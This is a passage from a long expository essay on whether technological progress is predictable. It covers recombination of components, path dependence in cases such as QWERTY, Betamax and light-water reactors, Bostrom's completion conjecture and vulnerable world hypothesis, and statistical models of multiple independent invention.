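| Cooking | 56,498 recipes | 381 ingredients | some |
| Software | 1,158 products | 993 development tools | many |

To make a product with c components, someone who has one of them still needs the other c − 1. If she triples her stock of components, her chance of having each of the others triples too, so the number of such products she can make with that component grows by a factor of about 3ᶜ⁻¹. This factor is 3 for products with two components and 729 for products with seven. Components that mostly appear in complicated products can therefore be used to make few products at first, but they catch up as her stock grows.

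Fink and colleagues compared a full kitchen of 381 ingredients with one that had only the first 127 in alphabetical order. The small kitchen could make 597 recipes, including 89 with cocoa and 43 with cayenne. The full kitchen could make more recipes with cayenne (7,950) than with cocoa (4,801). Cayenne recipes have 10.6 ingredients on average, compared with 7.2 for cocoa recipes.

They then tried to predict this reversal from the small kitchen alone. Multiplying the number of recipes of each size by the appropriate power of three gave 3,569 recipes for cayenne and 1,485 for cocoa. The ranking was right, although both numbers were less than half the true ones. But the ranking depended on a single recipe. The small kitchen contains just one cayenne recipe with eight ingredients, which contributes 3⁷, or 2,187, to the forecast. Without it, the forecast for cayenne would be 1,382, and cocoa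 would stay ahead.

The same calculation suggests two strategies for acquiring components. The short-sighted strategy is to pick the components that allow the most products now, and the far-sighted one is to pick those that will be most useful once the stock is larger. For English words, the two strategies hardly differ. In cooking, the short-sighted strategy yields twice as many products at first but half as many later. In software, it yields about ten times as many at first but is eventually overtaken. An early choice of component that later looks lucky may therefore have been predictable.

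This analysis covers only a fixed list of products that people had already invented. Fink and colleagues also averaged over possible orders of acquisition instead of following the order in which any firm acquired its tools. Their method could help a company decide which skills to learn next, but it can't identify a component that nobody has thought of or a product that isn't on any existing list.

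### Science as a map

*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* attributes most large leaps in invention to serendipity and recombination, and holds that causal understanding, which is always partial, can drive smaller improvements. This is fairly close to the view that inventors find new combinations only by luck. If that view were right, better theories would do little to speed inventors up.

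Fleming and Sorenson (2004) argue in *Science as a map in technological search* that science helps inventors find useful combinations more directly and avoid hopeless ones, and gives them a reason to continue after a failure. A chemist who knows why a reaction ought to work may try a tenth catalyst after nine have failed, when someone without a theory would probably stop.

Fleming and Sorenson tested the idea on about 17,000 American patents granted in 1990, using the number of later patents that cited each one as a measure of its value. They judged whether the inventors had used science by checking whether the patent cited scientific publications. To measure how strongly a patent's components interact, which is roughly what K represents in Kauffman's model, they treated the one or more narrow technical categories that examiners assign to each patent as its components. They scored how easily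 each category combines with others by dividing the number of different categories it had appeared with in earlier patents by the number of those patents. A category with 80 partners in 100 patents scores 0.8, and one with 20 partners in 100 patents scores 0.2. A patent's interdependence is its number of categories divided by the sum of their scores. Two categories that each score 0.8 give 2/1.6, or 1.25, and two that each score 0.2 give 2/0.4, or 5.

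Science helped most when the components interacted strongly. Citing science made little difference to how often later inventors cited the patent when the components were easy to combine. This is as the NK model would predict, because an inventor on a landscape with one peak can reach it by walking uphill, but on a rugged landscape she needs some indication of where the high peaks are.

The evidence is indirect. Inventors with scientific training may differ from others in talent or funding, and a lawyer can add a citation to a paper the inventors never used. Patents also record successes, so they cannot show how many hopeless combinations inventors skipped because of science. Still, talent alone does not easily explain the pattern, because talented inventors should also do better with easy components. The pattern also partly reconciles Miller with Deutsch. Trial and error may be enough for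 a bicycle, whose parts an inventor can improve mostly separately, while a rocket engine would take an impractical number of trials without theory.

### Stepping stones

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman doubt that people can usually plan a route to an ambitious invention. They argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that the stepping stones to such an invention rarely resemble it, so anyone who pursues only what looks like progress towards the goal will miss them.

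The idea came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor chose the ones she liked from a set of 15, and the site generated 15 variations on them. She could publish the result for other people to continue. Stanley, who taught at the University of Central Florida, began with another user's picture of an alien face, intending to breed more aliens, and ended up with a car (UCF, 2015). Another well-known picture, the Skull, descended from pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

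Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether a computer could find six Picbreeder images again by aiming at them. They used the same software but replaced the human visitor with a program that selected whatever looked most like the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 pictures per generation, or 4.5 million pictures per run. The program reached the simplest image in 14 runs, a crescent in 11 and an eye in one. It never reached the other three, including the Skull, which Picbreeder's users had found after 74 generations of 15 pictures, or about 1,100 pictures. The eye's early ancestors on Picbreeder look nothing like an eye, so a program that measured resemblance more accurately would have been even more likely to reject them.

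The comparison is not quite fair, because Picbreeder's users succeeded if they found any appealing picture, while the program had to find a particular one. Woolley and Stanley partly accept this, since they suggest that Picbreeder's real achievement is its steady production of interesting images rather than any single image. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that having a goal does harm. It is better evidence about forecasting, because a forecaster who names a specific future invention also picks one target among a vast number.

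An earlier experiment by Lehman and Stanley avoids this problem by giving both methods the same goal. They evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze where the direct route towards the exit leads into dead ends. Selecting the robots that finished closest to the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting those that finished somewhere new, regardless of the exit, solved it in 39. However, the maze was small and enclosed. When Lehman and Stanley opened an outer wall, so that robots could keep finding new places outside for ever, the search for novelty usually failed too.

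The history of technology also has unlikely stepping stones. According to Asterisk, the rotating cylinder of Samuel Colt's revolver inspired the device that the astronomer Pierre Janssen used to photograph Venus crossing the sun in 1874. Janssen's device inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's photographic gun, which in turn probably inspired Thomas Edison's movie camera of 1891. Sticky tape, invented in 1930, later allowed physicists to peel single layers of carbon, called graphene, from graphite. People remember such stories because they are surprising, but many links between inventions are ordinary, such as the one from the snaplock musket to the slightly better flintlock.

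Directed programmes have sometimes achieved ambitious goals. In May 1961, when the United States had only fifteen minutes' experience of human spaceflight, President Kennedy proposed landing a man on the moon before the end of the decade. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Defenders of Stanley and Lehman can reply that the most important stepping stones were already in place, and that the same proposal would have achieved nothing a century earlier. By 1961 rockets had reached orbit, and engineers were developing the large engines that Apollo would use.

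This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't cover everything that was still missing. NASA's plan required two spacecraft to meet and dock in orbit around the moon. Nobody had done this before, so astronauts in the Gemini programme practised in orbit around the Earth. Two Gemini capsules met there in December 1965 without docking, and in March 1966 Gemini 8 made the first docking, with an uncrewed target. Stanley and Lehman were right that this stepping stone would not resemble the goal of a man walking on the moon, but known physics was enough to identify it. The planners chose it because calculations of fuel and weight had shown that a lunar rendezvous would allow a much smaller rocket.

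In 1971, President Nixon cited the moon landing when he called for a similar effort against cancer. The government greatly increased funding, but biologists had no theory like orbital mechanics from which to work out the steps. One of the most important steps came in 1992, when Tasuku Honjo's laboratory in Kyoto discovered a protein called PD-1 while looking for genes that make immune cells die. Cancers can use PD-1 to switch off the immune cells that would attack them, and doctors now treat many kinds of cancer with drugs that block it.

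## Path dependence: when early choices persist and when they wash out

Inventors who start from different designs, or make the same discoveries in a different order, often build different things at first. If these differences fade with time, a forecaster can ignore them and ask which design works best. If they grow, she has to know about accidents that happened when hardly anyone used the technology.

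### How accidents grow or fade

The Pólya urn, in which each ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, is the simplest model of an accident that lasts. If it starts with one red ball and one white, any particular sequence of n draws that includes k reds has probability

k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!,

where k! means 1 × 2 × … × k. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the chance of drawing exactly k reds is 1/(n + 1), whatever k is. After 100 draws, for example, no reds, 50 reds and 100 reds each have a chance of 1 in 101. In the long run, red's share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

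Most of the uncertainty about red's final share disappears early. If the urn holds 10 balls and 7 are red, the final share will typically be within about 14 percentage points of 70 per cent. With 700 red balls out of 1,000, it will typically be within about 1.4 points. A forecaster who starts late can therefore predict the outcome well without knowing why red got ahead.

In this urn, a colour with 70 per cent of the balls comes up in 70 per cent of the draws. If the leading colour always came up more often than its share, say in 85 per cent of draws when it had 70 per cent of the balls, one colour would eventually fill almost the whole urn. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how a market could behave like this when a technology improves as more people adopt it. Arthur had set out the model in *On Competing Technologies and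 Historical Small Events* (1983).

In Arthur's model, people own old machines that wear out at unpredictable times. When a machine wears out, its owner must immediately replace it with technology A or technology B, and then keeps it. Half the owners prefer A and half prefer B. Say each owner initially values her favourite 2 units more than the alternative, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value. Someone who prefers A will then choose B only if B leads by more than 20 adoptions. So once either technology leads by 21, everyone chooses it and its lead grows for ever.

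Until then, the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, as if each owner tossed a coin. Let T(d) be the average number of further adoptions before one technology leads by 21, when A is now ahead by d. The next adoption changes d to d + 1 or d − 1, so

T(d) = 1 + ½T(d + 1) + ½T(d − 1), with T(21) = T(−21) = 0.

The solution is T(d) = 21² − d², where d is A's lead and T(d) is the average number of adoptions before one technology takes over the market. Starting from d = 0, this is 441 adoptions. A wins with probability (21 + d)/42, so a lead of only 6 raises its chance from 50 to 64 per cent.

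An observer who knows everybody's preferences can be sure that one technology will win, but she doesn't know the order in which the machines will wear out. If the preferences for A and B are equally strong, she can't predict the winner at the start any better than a coin toss. She does better if they are unequal. If B's supporters prefer it by only 1 unit, they switch when A leads by 11, and A's chance of winning is 21/32, or about 66 per cent. Arthur calls unknown details such as the order of replacement "small events", and he assumes that somebody with infinitely detailed knowledge could work them out. The outcome is therefore contingent for a forecaster who knows only the laws, even if nothing in the model is truly random.

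The outcome depends on how each adoption affects the people who choose later. The table compares three versions of the model.

| Effect of adoption on a technology's value | The leader's lead | A's final share |
|---|---|---|
| None | Wanders, but shrinks relative to the total | 50% |
| Lowers it | Stays within fixed limits | 50% |
| Raises it steadily | Passes a limit, then keeps growing | 0 or 100% |

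When adoption has no effect, the lead after 10,000 choices is typically about 100, which gives the leader 50.5 per cent of the market. Early accidents wash out because later choices outweigh them. Arthur's example of a technology that adoption makes less attractive is hydroelectric power, since builders use the best dam sites first. Even a technology that improves with use may not take over if the improvement stops early enough. In the numerical example, if improvement stopped after 15 adoptions, a technology could gain at most 1.5 units, which is too little to make anyone give up a 2-unit preference.

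The technology that wins may be the worse one. In an example from Arthur's 1989 article, the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from A and 4 from B, but B improves faster with adoption and is better once more than 30 people have adopted it. The first adopter chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and no one ever adopts B.

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, object that this result depends on what the adopters know. Suppose each adopter's payoff depends on how many people eventually use the same technology, and everyone knows there will be a hundred adopters. Then they can all choose B, and none would gain by switching to A alone. This is correct, but if they all expect one another to choose A, none would gain by switching to B alone either. Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that someone who owned B could sell it at a loss to the first thirty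 users and make a profit from the rest. Arthur had assumed that nobody owned either technology, so his model is most plausible for methods that anyone can use for free, such as a keyboard layout.

### The typewriter keyboard

Christopher Sholes, a printer in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on a typewriter in October 1867. He was the fifty-second person to invent one, according to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). The metal bars that carried the letters struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see them, and they tended to clash if she typed quickly. When a bar stuck, every further keystroke printed the same letter again, and she discovered this only when she lifted the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the clashes. In 1873 the gun maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics moved the R to the top row, which let salesmen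 type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, using only that row.

At the start of the 1880s there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. Rival inventors were building typewriters without type bars, which eliminated the problem of type bars clashing. Some of these used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row, DHIATENSOR, had enough letters to spell more than 70 per cent of English words. But when touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, its teachers used Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers bought machines that trained typists could use, and typists learned the layout that employers had. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily change their habits, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without type bars began to offer QWERTY too. QWERTY therefore became the standard while new designs were removing the reason for it,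 which was to keep type bars from clashing.

David thinks the industry standardised on "the wrong system". August Dvorak and William Dealey designed another keyboard layout in the 1930s, and David reports that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. If that were true, employers and typists would have been wasting money for decades.

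Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, examined these claims and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse. According to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak himself apparently helped oversee the Navy study. In a 1956 test for the US General Services Administration, typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout needed more than 25 days of practice to regain their old speed. Dvorak's supporters distrust that test because of Earl Strong, who ran it. Later simulations and experiments have mostly found little or no advantage for Dvorak.

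David argues that employers did not retrain typists because a typist could take her new skill to another employer. But if retraining repaid its cost in ten days, an employer would profit even if she left after a month. Anyone can now change a computer's keyboard layout in its settings for free, but very few people do. Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, goes further and argues that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs. There is good evidence that an early choice persisted but poor evidence that it did much harm.

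Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects, but nothing better was available. They compare this to someone who happens to part his hair on the left one day and does so for the rest of his life. In the second degree, the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third degree, the choice was an avoidable mistake, because someone knew of a better alternative, or could have found out about it, and there was a workable way to adopt it.

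They argue that economists have good evidence for harmless persistence and for mistakes visible only in hindsight, but have wrongly used it to support claims of avoidable mistakes. This is a fair criticism of the ten-day figure. But they also say that no better alternative is really available if getting everyone to switch together costs too much, which makes avoidable mistakes rare almost by definition. David replied to critics of path dependence that its policy implications are subtler than they presume.

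For a forecaster, whether QWERTY was a mistake matters less than whether it was predictable. Even when an early choice does no harm by persisting, she can't work out the winner from the merits of the designs, because several may be equally good. Nobody in 1860 could have derived the position of the R from the physics of levers.

### Early leads that did not last

Sony began selling its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. People could swap tapes only if their machines used the same format, so each sale should have made Betamax more attractive to the next buyer. Arthur has cited the later victory of the rival VHS format as a case in which the better product lost. Liebowitz and Margolis counter that the two machines were technically very similar, but that VHS had a larger cassette that held more tape. The first Betamax recorded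 for one hour, which was too short for a film. The VHS machine that the American company RCA launched in 1977 recorded for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Buyers' preference for longer recordings was evidently strong enough to overcome Sony's early lead.

Railway companies have sometimes abandoned a standard even after building thousands of miles of track to it. The economic-history encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* notes that a gauge, the distance between the rails, is more useful to a railway when more connecting lines use it. Most railways in the southern United States used a gauge of five feet, which prevented trains from running through to the North. As traffic between the regions grew, the companies agreed to change together, and in two days in 1886 their workers moved one rail along more than 11,000 miles of track. A few dozen companies could coordinate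 such a change more easily than hundreds of thousands of typists and their employers could.

Lock-in depends partly on who has to switch. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes it as a state in which everyone would be better off with the new technology, but no one gains by switching alone. An agreement to switch together, or a single owner, can end lock-in if the gain covers the cost of switching.

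### Why most reactors use ordinary water

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away, and most reactors also need a moderator to slow the neutrons that split uranium nuclei. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. It also absorbs some neutrons, so the fuel must contain more uranium-235, the easily split isotope, than natural uranium does. Reactors that use graphite or heavy water (water made with a heavier form of hydrogen) can run on natural uranium. Britain and France began with gas-cooled graphite reactors, and Canada chose heavy water.

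Light-water reactors now supply most of the world's nuclear electricity, although according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes light water's success largely to the US Navy, which adopted the technology early and developed it intensively for submarines. The submarine *Nautilus* went to sea under nuclear power in 1955, and the first full-scale American nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 with a reactor based on the Navy's work. American manufacturers could then offer a design with years of development behind it. France gave up its gas-cooled design for light water in 1969.

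The Navy had a physical reason to choose light water, unlike in Arthur's model, where a choice can depend on an accident such as a machine wearing out. A submarine needs a compact reactor, and light water allows one. The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium in its second nuclear submarine, *Seawolf*, but later replaced it with a water-cooled one. A forecaster who knew that submarines would come before power stations could have made a good case for light water from physics alone, but one who didn't know the order would have had much less reason to pick it.

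The evidence is mixed on whether light water is inferior to the alternatives, though Cowan says it is considered so. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors run hotter and turn about 41 per cent of their heat into electricity, compared with about 33 per cent for a typical light-water reactor, but they were very hard to build. Work on Dungeness B, the first to be ordered, began in 1965, and the plant produced no electricity until 1983. Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well, though heavy water is expensive. These comparisons somewhat favour light water, which had much more money and operating experience behind it. Nobody can now measure how good gas-cooled reactors would have become with the same support.

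Other reactor designs were available in the 1950s, but nobody knew which would make the best power station. In a later model by Cowan, which Liebowitz and Margolis discuss, every trial of a technology improves it and reveals more about how good it is. A technology that does well in early trials gets more trials, while a better one that starts poorly may never be tried again. Liebowitz and Margolis class this as an error that is avoidable in principle, since a central planner could pay for more experiments before choosing. For reactors, that would have meant building several kinds of full-sized power station and running them for years.

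Operating experience also later kept the industry with light water reactors. *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports that American utility executives wanted safer and simpler reactors but rejected any radical departure from proven technology and strongly favoured light water. This was probably sensible for each company, because the first to buy an unfamiliar reactor would pay to learn lessons that later buyers could use.

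### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Typists can type on any of these keyboards, and all these reactors generate electricity. Early choices may affect only which design provides a capability, not whether people eventually get it. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is a strong version of this idea. He conjectures that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

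Bostrom thinks neglected capabilities will arrive anyway, because people may reach them by an indirect route, or because general improvements in instruments and understanding may make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He accepts that spending research money differently could make some capabilities arrive sooner.

He also gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but so difficult that people would never reach it, however long they tried. Or an important capability might require a technology that people could develop but never do, even though research in general continues. The conjecture covers only what happens if research continues, so if research effectively stops, the conjecture isn't false, but it gives no reason to expect the missing capabilities.

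A simple calculation shows how people could keep searching for ever and still miss something. Suppose a search starts in year 2, and the chance of success in year t, given that nobody has succeeded before, is 1/t. The chance that the search is still unsuccessful after year N is

(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × ((N − 1)/N) = 1/N.

This probability of failure falls towards zero, so discovery is certain in the long run. If the chance of discovery in year t is 1/t² instead, the probability of failure through year N is (N + 1)/(2N), which falls only towards one half. There is then a one-half chance that the discovery is never made, even though the search could succeed in any year.

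| Found by the end of year | Yearly chance 1/t | Yearly chance 1/t² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 45% |
| 100 | 99% | 49.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 49.95% |

Discovery is certain only if the yearly chances add up to infinity. Chances of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do, but chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to only about 0.64. Bostrom's argument about better instruments is a reason to expect the chance to rise, or at least not to fall that fast. If it never drops below some fixed amount, even one in ten thousand a year, discovery is certain. But the chance could also fall quickly, for example if the last people who understood a neglected approach retired and nobody had a reason to learn it. People might then leave a capability undiscovered even though no physical obstacle stood in the way, like Callander's searchers, who stop at an unappealing design because the next trial is too risky.

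The word "all" also makes the conjecture demanding. If there are a thousand important capabilities and people have an independent 99.9 per cent chance of finding each, they have only a 37 per cent chance of finding every one. A weaker claim, that people will obtain most of them, is much more likely to be true, and Bostrom suggests that someone might accept the general idea while looking for exceptions.

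EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states a looser version, without the words "important basic". It is the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. This is almost certainly false. If making a particular protein counts as a capability, there are far too many possible proteins for people ever to make them all. Bostrom's own version avoids this objection but is somewhat vague, because people may disagree about which capabilities are important and basic. It also sets no deadline, so failing to develop a capability by any given date wouldn't refute it.

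### Designs, order and capabilities

"Path-dependent" can describe which design people adopt, the order in which they obtain capabilities, or which capabilities they ever obtain. The conjecture rules out only the third kind of path dependence, and only for important basic capabilities. It is compatible with QWERTY lasting forever, and with light-water reactors becoming the standard for nuclear power stations because of their use in submarines.

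However, a choice between designs can delay a capability if the designs do not do quite the same things. Water leaves a typical light-water reactor at a little over 300 °C, while some gas-cooled reactors reach 700 °C or more, which is hot enough to supply heat for many chemical processes. This capability received much less attention while the industry concentrated on light water, but Germany ran a small high-temperature reactor from 1967 to 1988, and China put a larger one, with helium at 750 °C, into commercial operation in 2023. Bostrom expects late arrivals like this, but one example can't show that delayed capabilities always arrive, and nobody can list the capabilities that people have missed altogether. Societies that developed separately provide better evidence.

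### Why order can matter even if everything arrives

Bostrom adds that even if people eventually develop all these capabilities, the order in which they do so may affect the outcome. Suppose that a weapon and a defence against it are both certain to arrive, and that each year with the weapon but without the defence carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the weapon comes fifty years earlier, the chance of catastrophe before the defence arrives is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. If the defence comes first, people end up with the same two technologies without going through that dangerous period.

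In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Unlike in Pólya's urn, nobody puts the balls back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed blessings, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks it is partly luck that nobody has drawn a black ball yet. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if physics had allowed people to make one from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have kept such ordinary materials from everyone who might want to destroy a city.

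Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably prevent small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and states cannot reliably solve global problems together. Some people would also be motivated to use a destructive technology. Bostrom does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, and nobody knows whether a technology that would by default destroy civilisation is waiting to be discovered.

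If some possible invention could cause a civilisation to collapse, the order of discovery can permanently affect which capabilities that civilisation obtains. A civilisation that first develops good detectors, vaccines or means of international control may survive the dangerous invention and go on to obtain everything else. One that makes the dangerous invention first may collapse, ending its research before it obtains the remaining capabilities. Neither outcome would contradict the completion conjecture, which applies only if development efforts continue.

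Nuclear fission could easily have been discovered years earlier. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and almost certainly split some of its nuclei, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. Chemists in Berlin found the evidence for fission in December 1938, about nine months before the Second World War began in Europe. If Fermi's group had recognised what they had done, governments would have had more than five years of peace to start work on a bomb. The physics and the eventual capability would have been the same, but Germany or another country might well have had the bomb before the war ended.

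Bostrom recommends trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive, by slowing down dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect against them. This requires someone to recognise the danger in advance and get other researchers to cooperate. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that fission might release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and asked colleagues in several countries to keep their measurements secret. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had also measured the neutrons from fission, and published its results that spring.

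## How often history has repeated the same inventions

We can't rerun history to see whether Fermi's group would recognise fission the second time, so the closest substitute is to look for inventions that people made more than once without copying each other. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, think such repetitions are so common that technology could hardly have gone differently. In *The future of AI is already written*, they claim that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, where barriers may delay the water but cannot keep it from the valley floor. They infer that AI systems able to do every human job are inevitable, and that people can only decide whether to speed up their arrival.

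The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at the company. Inevitability is a convenient belief for a firm that wants to bring the outcome about, though this doesn't make the historical evidence wrong. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago accepts that inventions depend on earlier ones and that people often invent the same thing at once, but he denies that this determines what people work on next. He writes that nobody needs bigger arrows in order to build bigger shields. Drago isn't disinterested either, since he co-founded an AI company, Workshop Labs, and wants engineers to build systems that assist workers.

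### What counts as the same invention

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of making aluminium. Both dissolved aluminium oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passed an electric current through it. Inventions that two or more people or societies make independently are called multiples. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such inventions and discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected more than 260 and argued that multiples were the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once needed a special explanation. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), a case against the usual theories of patent law, the legal scholar Mark Lemley states that almost every significant new technology came from two or more teams working independently at about the same time.

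A list of multiples cannot show what share of inventions were multiples, because it leaves out those that had only one inventor. If Ogburn and Thomas's 148 cases came from a total of 200 inventions, 74 per cent were multiples, but if the total was 20,000, fewer than 1 per cent were. Famous cases are also a biased sample, since people remember the quarrel between Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray over the telephone because both men's lawyers went to the patent office on the same day.

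Some of the matches are also loose. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes a theorem about hexagons with dates of 1639, 1719–20 and 1820, and much of the list is mathematics and astronomy rather than technology. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), dispute Lemley's facts about Edison, the Wrights, Watt and others. In a second IPWatchdog article (2011), they complain that some of his sources don't establish that the cases were inventions or that they were simultaneous.

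Part of this disagreement is about how finely to describe an invention. Many people worked on steam engines in the eighteenth century, as Lemley says, but far fewer, perhaps only James Watt, thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel. Similarly, a historian could call the light-emitting diode a multiple invention or a single one that took forty years. According to Asterisk, a Soviet scientist had one working in 1927, two American companies reinvented it in 1962, and the first practical displays came in 1968.

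Brian Potter set out explicit rules in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). He took about 190 major inventions from the years 1800 to 1970, using a list on Wikipedia, and looked for other people who had independently done at least one of three things:

- described the invention, with a mechanism that could plausibly have worked;
- made a serious effort to build it on a workable principle;
- succeeded, or nearly succeeded.

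Of the 190 inventions, 105 (55 per cent) met at least one of these tests, and 72 (38 per cent) had more than one success or near-success. For example, inventors in England and Scotland made more than thirty attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, and seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. The share of multiples didn't clearly change over time or differ between fields such as chemistry and electrical engineering.

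Independence is harder to judge than success. Potter excluded Thomas Hancock's vulcanised rubber because Hancock apparently started by examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. In other cases, Potter had to trust historians who said two inventors worked separately.

Even Potter's strictest test mostly measures whether people repeated a capability. Carl Gustaf de Laval and Charles Parsons both built steam turbines in the 1880s. De Laval aimed jets of steam at a single wheel, which had to spin extremely fast to use the steam's energy efficiently. Parsons let the pressure fall in small steps across many sets of blades, so his turbine could turn more slowly. Jack Kilby joined the parts of his first integrated circuit with fine wires, while Robert Noyce proposed laying metal connections directly onto the chip. A forecaster who predicted a steam turbine or an integrated circuit would have been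 right in either case without knowing which design to expect.

### Ordinary discoveries have fewer backups

Potter chose inventions that changed the world, which are the most likely to have attracted competitors. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* looks at studies that tried to include everything in a field. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said someone had beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Of the protein structures that biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017, 2.9 per cent had more than one independent discoverer. Patents give a much lower figure. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, which is about 0.02 per cent of the patents from a similar period.

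Clancy uses the figures for academic papers to estimate how likely a discovery is to remain unmade if its discoverer gives up. If someone else has a 3 per cent chance of making it each year, the chance that nobody has made it after twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or 54 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, it is 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent. He thinks the higher rate may apply to ideas that people can see will be important, since more people compete to discover them first. In the protein study, papers on structures with several discoverers received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

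This suggests that if the original inventors had failed, others would probably have made the main advances in science and technology, but were much less likely to have reproduced the details. Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of being missed are those whose importance becomes clear only later. Potter's list includes some inventions of this kind, such as electrical induction, and he still found that many inventions on the list were made independently by more than one person. However, he did not count the inventions of this kind separately, and he calls this weak evidence.

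Wars have also separated researchers for long enough to test whether their work diverges. After 1914, scientists cited papers from enemy countries 85 per cent less than before, and the two sides' topics grew further apart each year until the fighting ended. During the Cold War, American mathematicians missed whole areas of Soviet work. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems. This evidence concerns published research, so we can infer little from it about whether engineers would have built different machines.

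### How many multiples chance would produce

The Psychologist describes how a sociologist might argue from Edison and Swan's light bulbs. If either man had never been born, the other would have made the lamp, so the lamp was inevitable. In 1979 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose many people might make a certain invention, each with a small, independent chance of doing so before news of anyone else's success arrives. If the average number who succeed is μ, the probability that exactly k succeed is

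P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ)/k!.

With an average of one inventor per invention, μ = 1, and the model gives these results:

| Independent inventors | Share of all possible inventions | Share of inventions actually made |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | — |
| 1 | 37% | 58% |
| 2 | 18% | 29% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 13% |

So 26 per cent of possible inventions have more than one inventor, and more than a third have none. A historian can study only the inventions that somebody made, and 42 per cent of those would be multiples. She might conclude from this that technology was nearly inevitable.

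Fitting the same formula to Potter's count gives a μ of about 0.89 if 38 per cent of the inventions that people made had more than one success. People then missed e^(−0.89), or 41 per cent, of the possibilities. Counting all 105 of his multiples raises μ to about 1.44 and lowers the missing share to 24 per cent. Merton's collection allows a separate check. Under the formula, the ratio of triples to pairs is μ/3, so his 51 triples and 179 pairs give a μ of about 0.85.

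However, the model fails for inventions with very many inventors. With μ = 1, only about one possible invention in a million should have nine inventors, yet Ogburn and Thomas's short list has nine claimants for the telescope. Some of those claims are doubtful, but the more likely explanation is that μ varies greatly between inventions. If half of all possible inventions were obvious, with μ = 1.9, and half were obscure, with μ = 0.1, the average would still be one, but people would miss only 15 per cent of the obvious ones and 90 per cent of the obscure ones. This split fits Clancy's evidence better than using the same μ for every invention.

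An invention that nobody makes in the time news takes to spread may still be made later. If each generation had a fresh chance with μ = 1, only 5 per cent of possible inventions would remain unmade after three generations. Simonton's calculation shows that frequent multiples don't imply inevitability, but it doesn't refute Bostrom's completion conjecture, which sets no deadline.

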